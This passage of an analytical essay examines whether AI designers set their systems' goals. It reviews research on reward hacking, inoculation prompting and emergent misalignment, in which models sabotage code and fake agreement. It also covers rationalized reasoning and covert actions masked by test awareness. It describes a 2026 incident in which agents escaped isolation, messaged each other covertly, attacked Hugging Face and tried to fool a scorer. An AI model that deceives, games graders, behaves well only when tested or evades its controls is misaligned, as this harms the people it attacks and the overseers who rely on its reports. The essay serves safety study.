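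The result counts against the hope that a perfect verifier will produce a model with the right motives. It is less clear how often the problem would arise in ordinary training, where suspicious reasoning would be rarer because the developer doesn't encourage cheating and then delete the evidence. The researchers also didn't train a model on the honest code without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation more directly.

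Turner counts the study as a success for his view that reward strengthens the computations behind an action. Another commenter distinguished written reasoning from hidden computation. Training on a line of written reasoning makes that line more likely, because it is part of the output. But the update favours the easiest way to produce the same text, which needn't be the computation that originally produced it. The study tests the effect on written reasoning, so it leaves open whether reward strengthens the hidden computation.

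### Cheating with permission

If a model's reasoning while it cheats matters, a developer could try to change the meaning of the cheating instead of preventing it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inoculation Prompting* by asking for the bad behaviour during training and leaving the request out afterwards.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen-2-7B on solutions that returned a hard-coded value to pass a visible test. Some training prompts were ordinary, while others asked for code that works on the given test and fails on other inputs. The solutions were identical, but models trained with the request cheated less and wrote more correct programs when later given ordinary prompts. With two of the four requests, the model even performed better than before training, although every training solution was a cheat. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so changing the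 prompt between training and testing doesn't alone explain the result.

The toy model of strategies suggests why this might work. In it, imitating an example raises the score of its strategy in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the strategy's current probability. If a model special-cases the tests 10% of the time, this factor is 0.9. If a request to cheat has already raised that rate to 90%, the factor is only 0.1, so the model learns much less from the example. Consistent with this, prompts that drew more of the bad behaviour from the original model usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests.

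But the calculation can't be the whole explanation, because the requests worked even though none of them made the original Qwen model cheat at all. Perhaps the model learned to connect cheating with being asked to cheat.

The method is also sensitive to wording. In a test of flattery, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

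MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and Redwood Research, obtained a similar result with reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model in coding environments that Anthropic had used for real training and that could be cheated. The model learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in ways unrelated to passing tests, such as sabotaging code and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

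Of these experiments, this one is the most relevant to the coding model. A test script that checks only the submitted code gives a permitted cheat and a forbidden one the same reward, so the difference in later behaviour must have come from something other than the reward. However, the researchers had already taught the model about ways to cheat, through documents or prompts, so the study doesn't show how often a model would end up behaving the same way without that help.

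A less comforting interpretation of inoculation is that the misbehaviour remains but depends on the prompt. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code while telling them, "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When that instruction was removed after training, the models passed the usual tests for wider misbehaviour much more often than models trained on the same code without it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) then gave GPT-4.1 models trained this way a range of other instructions, and the models misbehaved under some of them, including harmless ones.

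So inoculation may sometimes leave bad behaviour in place and make it harder to trigger. Those models learned by imitating insecure code, and the result may not carry over to Anthropic's models. Still, a developer who relies on inoculation should test the model with many different prompts, not just the standard one.

### Reasons that follow the choice

Instructions given to a model later may also conflict with its training. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied this with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Some questions offered a choice between a safe option and a risky one. One copy of the model got a reward of 1 for recommending the safe option, and another got 1 for recommending the risky one. Apart from a small penalty for bad formatting, the reward did not depend on the models' reasoning.

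The researchers then gave each model written principles that called for the opposite choice. As training went on, the models followed the principles less and less, and in their reasoning they distorted the principles to justify their choices. In one example, the model trained to be safe had to choose between a garden that might contain treasure and a bamboo grove that certainly contained something useful. Its principles called for seeking the highest payoff. It chose the grove and claimed that the certainty of finding something there was the highest payoff.

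Here the researchers did change the reward between the two copies, and this determined what each model chose. The reward didn't require distorted reasoning, which appeared only when the new principles conflicted with the rewarded choice.

Much of the effect's strength came from the prompt, which told the model to decide what it wanted first, then explain how each principle supported its choice, and then explain away any conflict. People given those instructions would rationalize too. Howe and Carroll report a smaller but still meaningful rise when they asked the model only to work through the principles. A separate test rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests and later gave it principles against harm. This also produced distorted reasoning, although the test didn't first ask for the model's preference.

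The language model that judged the reasoning was also unreliable. After one round of training, the safe model still followed the risky principles almost 60% of the time, but the judge rated only 45% of its reasoning as mostly genuine. Each test set had only about 60 questions.

### Does different behaviour mean a different goal?

These experiments are good evidence that the same reward function can produce systems that behave differently elsewhere. To infer that the systems have different *goals* is a further step, because at least three other changes could produce the same difference. Training might have taught a narrow habit, brought out a different persona (the kind of character that a language model plays), or changed what the model takes its instructions to allow. Further tests could help to separate them:

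| Explanation | What a further test should find |
|---|---|
| Narrow habit | The behaviour depends on familiar cues and fails when the usual route is blocked |
| Persona | Unrelated traits change together, and a prompt that calls for another character changes them back |
| Reading of instructions | A clear statement of what is allowed changes the behaviour |
| Goal | The system finds new routes to the same result, under varied cues and instructions |

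The CoinRun agent passes part of the test for a goal, since it gets around unfamiliar obstacles on its way to the right. But a habit of moving right and jumping over whatever is in the way would produce much the same behavior. An experimenter could distinguish a goal from a habit with a level where the only route to the right-hand end starts with a long detour to the left.

In the Alice and Bob case, a rule that links labels to answers or refusals describes the patterns completely, so calling them goals adds nothing. Barzdukas and colleagues call them conditional policies. A habit of thinking about tests, which sometimes leads to special-casing, would be enough to explain why the model trained on honest answers learned to cheat, without assuming it had a new goal.

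Anthropic's result is harder to explain as a habit, because sabotage and false displays of agreement don't resemble the tricks the model had practised. A goal of passing tests doesn't obviously explain them either. The persona explanation fits better. A model that cheats against its developer's wishes may come to act like a character who would also do other bad things. Permission may prevent this, because the model is then only doing what the prompt allows. The results in *Conditional misalignment* also fit, if some harmless prompts bring back the bad character. But none of these studies isolated a persona directly, and permission also changes how the model reads its instructions, so the two explanations are hard to distinguish.

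Howe and Carroll's models went against explicit principles, which is evidence against the view that misbehaviour comes only from misread instructions. But the models may have had only a strong habit of choosing the safe option and then trying to justify it, without any wider aim. The grader gap in OpenAI's o3 is better evidence of an aim, because it varies with what the model believes about its grader.

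A developer may not need to settle on one explanation before acting, because a coding model that deletes a customer's files out of habit does as much damage as one that deletes them on purpose. The explanation matters more for predicting what the model will do next. A habit should appear whenever its cue does, so ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding it. A model pursuing a goal might behave well until it finds a better way to reach it, and might also behave well because it is being tested.

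Although there are several experiments, they provide limited evidence about ordinary training. Barzdukas and colleagues wrote their characters into the model, Azarbal and colleagues used a prompt to introduce the suspicious reasoning, and Howe and Carroll chose rewards to conflict with later principles. Anthropic used real environments, but its model had been prepared beforehand. A stronger experiment would train two versions of an ordinary pretrained model with the same production reward until their scores matched, then block their usual ways of succeeding on tasks with no grader present.

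## The claim that designers set an AI system's objectives

A common reassurance about AI is that people decide what it aims at. For a system trained by reinforcement learning, the argument runs:

- People write the reward function.
- A trained system pursues what its reward function states.
- So people set the system's objectives.

"Objectives" has to mean learned goals in this argument. If it meant reward functions, the conclusion would only repeat that people write reward functions, and a customer would learn nothing about what the coding model will do. The argument therefore depends on trained systems pursuing the outcomes their rewards specify. The CoinRun agent didn't do this, since it was rewarded for getting the coin but ran to the right. Barzdukas and colleagues rewarded correct answers in two training runs, and in each run the model learned to refuse the questions it learned to answer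 in the other.

People don't always write the reward function. DeepSeek's proof-writing model got most of its reward from a verifier that was itself a trained model. A proponent of the argument can reply that people designed the verifier's training, but the premise about what trained systems pursue is much harder to defend.

### Andreessen's denial

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen comes close to this conclusion in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, he describes AI as "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". He calls the idea that it might decide to kill us a "superstitious handwave".

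But he doesn't claim that designers give AI systems their goals. Fortune (2023) quotes him as writing that "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", and his reason is that it isn't alive. If he is right, designers haven't set any goals. Only the phrase "controlled by people" resembles the argument's conclusion, and it doesn't follow from the fact that people build and own a system. A company can build, own and use software that does things nobody at the company foresaw.

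Whether a system is alive also has little to do with whether its behaviour shows a goal. Wladawsky-Berger compares AI to a car or a toaster, but a toaster works the same way however its output will be judged. Whether the late checkpoint of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. Anyone who doesn't call this a goal still needs another way to predict the behaviour.

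### A cost that the system consults

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes a more careful claim about systems he wants to build. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (Wollowski, 2024) summarizes LeCun's 2022 position paper of the same name, which proposes machines driven by "intrinsic objectives" rather than external rewards. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) describes the aim as systems that can learn, reason and plan, "yet are steerable and safe".

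The proposed system has a world model, which predicts what would happen after each possible action, and a cost module, which gives the predicted situations a number for how bad they are. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* divides the cost module into two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, and training can't change it. The critic is a trained network that predicts how much intrinsic cost will come later. In outline, the system looks for the sequence of actions

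$$a^* = \arg\min_{a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}} \left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C(s_t) + V(s_T) \right]$$

where $C$ is the intrinsic cost, $V$ is the critic's prediction, and $s_t$ is the situation that the world model expects at step $t$.

Like other run-time planners, this system uses its objective whenever it plans, so the premise that it pursues what its designer wrote is nearly true by construction. This doesn't support the same premise about the coding model.

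Learning can still lead LeCun's planner to choose actions that do worse on the cost its designer specified. Suppose the intrinsic cost adds 1 for each hour of work and 1 for each customer complaint. Repairing a bug takes three hours and leads to no complaints. Deleting the test that reveals the bug takes one hour and leads to 20 complaints next month, beyond the planner's horizon. If the critic learned from a period when passing tests meant few complaints, it may predict no later cost in either case. The planner then compares 3 with 1 and deletes the test, although the complaints bring the actual cost of deletion to 21.

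Planning is also slow, so LeCun (2022) proposes training a fast policy to copy the actions the planner finds, which lets the system act without planning. This policy learns from examples of good choices and doesn't compute the cost itself, so what it does in a new situation depends on how it generalizes from those examples, as with the coding model. A developer who wanted LeCun's guarantee would have to use the planner in unfamiliar situations, and would need some way to recognize them.

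LeCun's design gives a designer more control over what the system optimizes than a reward does, but the designer still has to find the right cost function. Nobody knows how to express "code that a colleague can maintain", for example, as a fixed function of predicted situations.

### Responsibility, origin and choice

People who say that designers set a system's objectives may just mean that designers are responsible for what it does. If the coding model deletes a customer's database, the developer who chose its tasks, wrote its verifier and released it is responsible, whether or not the model was aiming at anything. The gap between rewards and learned goals adds to the developer's duties, because a developer who has only written a sensible reward hasn't taken enough care.

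Or they may mean that a system has no aims unconnected to its training. This is mostly true too. The coding model's parameters come from training on text and then on rewards, and its dispositions have no other source. But training can produce an aim that nobody wanted. Azarbal and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on honest solutions, and it cheated more afterwards. A language model's immediate aims also depend on its prompt and whatever else it reads while working. Training explains how the model responds to these inputs, but doesn't by itself explain what it will be trying to do at a given moment.

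The claim that designers choose what an AI system aims at is wrong, at least if choosing means picking an aim and reliably getting it. Rewards do have a large influence. When Howe and Carroll reversed which option they rewarded, their models reversed their recommendations. But in experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues, a label on the questions had just as large an effect while the rule for rewarding answers stayed the same.

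### Everything else that developers control

Defenders of the claim can fairly object that designers control more than the reward. Designers also choose the pretraining text, the tasks, the prompts, the starting model and when to stop training. Several of the experiments that count against reward as the sole cause of a learned goal show how effective these other choices can be. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels made the CoinRun agent much more reliable. Changing the prompt during training prevented much of the wider misbehaviour in an Anthropic model that learned to cheat.

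The revised argument is that developers set the learned goal because they control everything that shapes it. This argument is better, and ordinary experience partly supports it, since companies that want a polite assistant that writes code generally get one.

Still, controlling the causes of an outcome is different from choosing the outcome, unless one can predict it. The developers of the agent that followed its partner through the coloured spheres controlled its whole environment, but they hadn't designed it to follow a partner that was always wrong.

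Developers don't have to predict everything, because they can test a model, find a bad aim and train again. This is probably the main reason their products work as well as they do. But repeated testing and retraining select for models that do well on the developer's tests, and a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will also pass.

### Writing the objective in words

Developers also write down what they want in ordinary language. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and the companies use these documents in training. If the coding model's developer writes "never special-case the tests" and trains the model to follow that rule, the developer clearly seems to have set an objective.

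A written rule can't change a model's weights until something turns it into a training signal, often another model that judges whether an answer follows the rule. The judge has to interpret the rule, and its interpretation determines what the training rewards. Under a rule against special-casing, for example, a judge could treat a table of tax rates written directly into a program as a violation or as a normal part of tax software.

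Whether training favours honest fixes also depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose again that an honest fix passes the tests 80% of the time and that special-casing always passes. If the judge catches a share $q$ of special-casing and cancels the reward, special-casing earns $1 - q$ on average, so honest fixes earn more when $q$ is above 0.2. If the tasks are harder and honest fixes pass only 5% of the time, $q$ has to be above 0.95. With a judge that catches 60% of special-casing, training favours keeping the rule on the easier tasks and breaking it on the harder ones, even though the developer worded the rule identically for both.

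In December 2024, OpenAI introduced *deliberative alignment* to try to teach a model the rules themselves. The model first answers prompts that include the relevant rules and refers to them in its reasoning. A judge model selects the answers that best follow the rules. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model to reproduce the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge with access to the rules scores the answers without seeing the chain of thought.

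Azarbal and colleagues also deleted a prompt before training on the answers that prompt had produced, and the unwanted reasoning remained. Deliberative alignment uses the same effect on purpose to keep reasoning that the developer wants. It therefore affects the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, which an outcome reward does not specify.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that they had trained o3 and o4-mini on rules against covert actions, in which a model secretly withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

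The measured rate of covert actions fell thirtyfold, but the models often noted in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. If a model recognized 97% of the tests and never acted covertly in those, but still did so 13% of the time when it thought it wasn't being tested, its measured rate would be $0.03 \times 13\%$, or about 0.4%. This is an extreme case. The real drop probably reflects both better conduct and better recognition of tests, and the overall figure can't separate the two.

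Written rules change a model's behaviour, and outsiders can hold a developer to them. But the rules don't establish whether the model's objective is to be honest or to look honest to whoever wrote them.

### From "human-defined" to "explicit or implicit"

Legal definitions have moved away from the idea that people define every objective. In 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In November 2023 it replaced that phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives". In its 2024 explanatory memorandum, the OECD gives large language models as an example of systems whose objective comes from training data and is not explicitly programmed.

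Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act uses the same words as the OECD's newer definition. The Act's preamble adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose, which is roughly the use the provider specifies. This is close to the distinction between a learned goal and an intended goal.

The change matters for responsibility because, under the 2019 wording, a company could at least have argued that a system with an objective no human defined wasn't an AI system. The newer wording covers the system regardless of how it got its objective, and the provider's duties don't depend on whether it chose that objective. A legislator can hold designers responsible without believing that they choose their systems' objectives.

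These definitions still don't show what goes on inside a model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's definition give the optimization of a cumulative reward as an example of an explicit objective. For the coding model, that is the training objective. Any goal the model has learned would be an implicit objective, and it could be quite different from the training objective.

### What open weights reveal

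If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, examine its internal activations and train it further. Redwood Research could teach gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to cheat on unit tests because their developers had released the weights. However, publishing the weights may not reveal what the developer told the model to pursue.

The weights don't contain the reward function, and it can't always be inferred from them. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, so a passing attempt gets the same advantage whether the developer gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, or 10 for a pass and 5 for a failure. Two training runs, one with each of these reward schemes, would end with identical weights if their random choices were the same.

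That example is harmless because both rewards rank the attempts in the same way. A more worrying example involves two verifiers, where one rejects any submission with an edited test file and the other accepts such submissions. If the model never edits a test file during training, both verifiers give the same rewards, so training again produces the same weights and nobody could tell from them which rule the developer had written.

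The training tasks are missing too. Outsiders know the rules DeepSeek used to reward R1-Zero because DeepSeek described them in a paper, not because it released the model. Without the tasks, they can't easily check which cues coincided with reward, and CoinRun shows how much that can matter.

The learned goal, by contrast, must be in the weights, as must anything else that disposes the model to act as it does. But no parameter is labelled with a goal, so researchers have to find it by experiment, for instance by changing what the model believes about its grader or suppressing an internal representation and seeing what changes. Open weights let many more people run such experiments. They also let people retrain the model, so the designer who shaped a particular copy may be unknown to the original developer.

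### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible.

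METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, each a running copy of a model, found a way to exchange messages when they were supposed to work alone. Each agent had to exploit a given program through a given weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. Its instructions ruled out any other method. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

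Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the right string for any task without doing it. OpenAI's scorer checked only the string, so that would have been enough for full marks. But the agents had read a paper about the benchmark and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the string. They spent days trying to find out how this imagined scorer worked and how to fool it, in OpenAI's words "for no improvement on evaluation score".

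| Sense of "objective" | In the July tests |
|---|---|
| What OpenAI wanted | A measure of how well its models can exploit software |
| What the instructions asked for | The string, obtained through the given weakness |
| What the scorer checked | The string |
| What most of the attacking agents seemed to pursue | A pass from a stricter scorer that OpenAI wasn't running |

METR's evidence for the last row comes from the agents' written reasoning. It had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in information about the scorer or access to it, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. It also relied for the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents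 it was reading about.

Even so, habit seems an unlikely explanation. When one route failed, the agents looked for others, and they kept doing so for days. By the tests that distinguish a goal from a habit, this is much better evidence of a goal than the CoinRun agent's running to the right.

The agents' goal is harder to determine. Some sacrificed their own runs to gather information for others, which an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do. One of them reasoned that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero", because it thought the scorer would disqualify it anyway. Others shared discoveries that couldn't help with their own tasks.

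The incident also doesn't settle Turner's forecasts. The agents tried to influence how they were scored, which he treats as a mark of a reward optimizer. But most of their tasks were impossible, so they never faced a clear choice between completing the task and getting a higher score. They were also being tested, not trained, so they received no reward.

Training may still explain part of the behaviour. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that rewards had reinforced it. It believes the unauthorized messages began as a generalization from tasks on which agents were allowed to work together, although nobody wrote a reward for helping unrelated agents cheat. This explanation relies on OpenAI's own account, because METR's investigation didn't cover the training.

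Some of the agents' aims came from other agents. One hesitated over running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on a message board and set a deadline. A few others read the same board, decided the attack was wrong and left. Since about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single model, these differences make it hard to name one objective that OpenAI had set for all of them.

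OpenAI describes the attack as "dangerous actions that no human directed", which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's "controlled by people". The prompts ruled out what the agents did, and METR found that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. Even if the agents were only machines responding to prompts, the description "it wants to know how the scorer works" was more useful than the instructions for predicting their next move.

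None of this makes OpenAI less responsible. An internal team had noticed agents using a message board in late May. OpenAI also had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning, but didn't run them on these tests. It later found that the monitors would have alerted the company more than a day before the break-in. In a later evaluation, the system prompt and software that surround the model in ChatGPT cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had several effective ways to prevent the attack, most of which didn't involve the reward.

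OpenAI is also adding graders that assess how a model does a task, not only whether it succeeds. Some of them reward a model for recognizing that a task is broken or for stopping safely. On an impossible task, an honest attempt earns nothing, while a cheat that a judge catches 90% of the time earns 0.1 on average. A reward of 0.3 for reporting the problem would make reporting better than cheating. But if the grader also gave 0.3 for abandoning a task that the model can solve honestly 5% of the time, the model would earn more by giving up than by trying. The grader therefore has to distinguish impossible tasks from solvable ones, which the people who built this benchmark often couldn't do.
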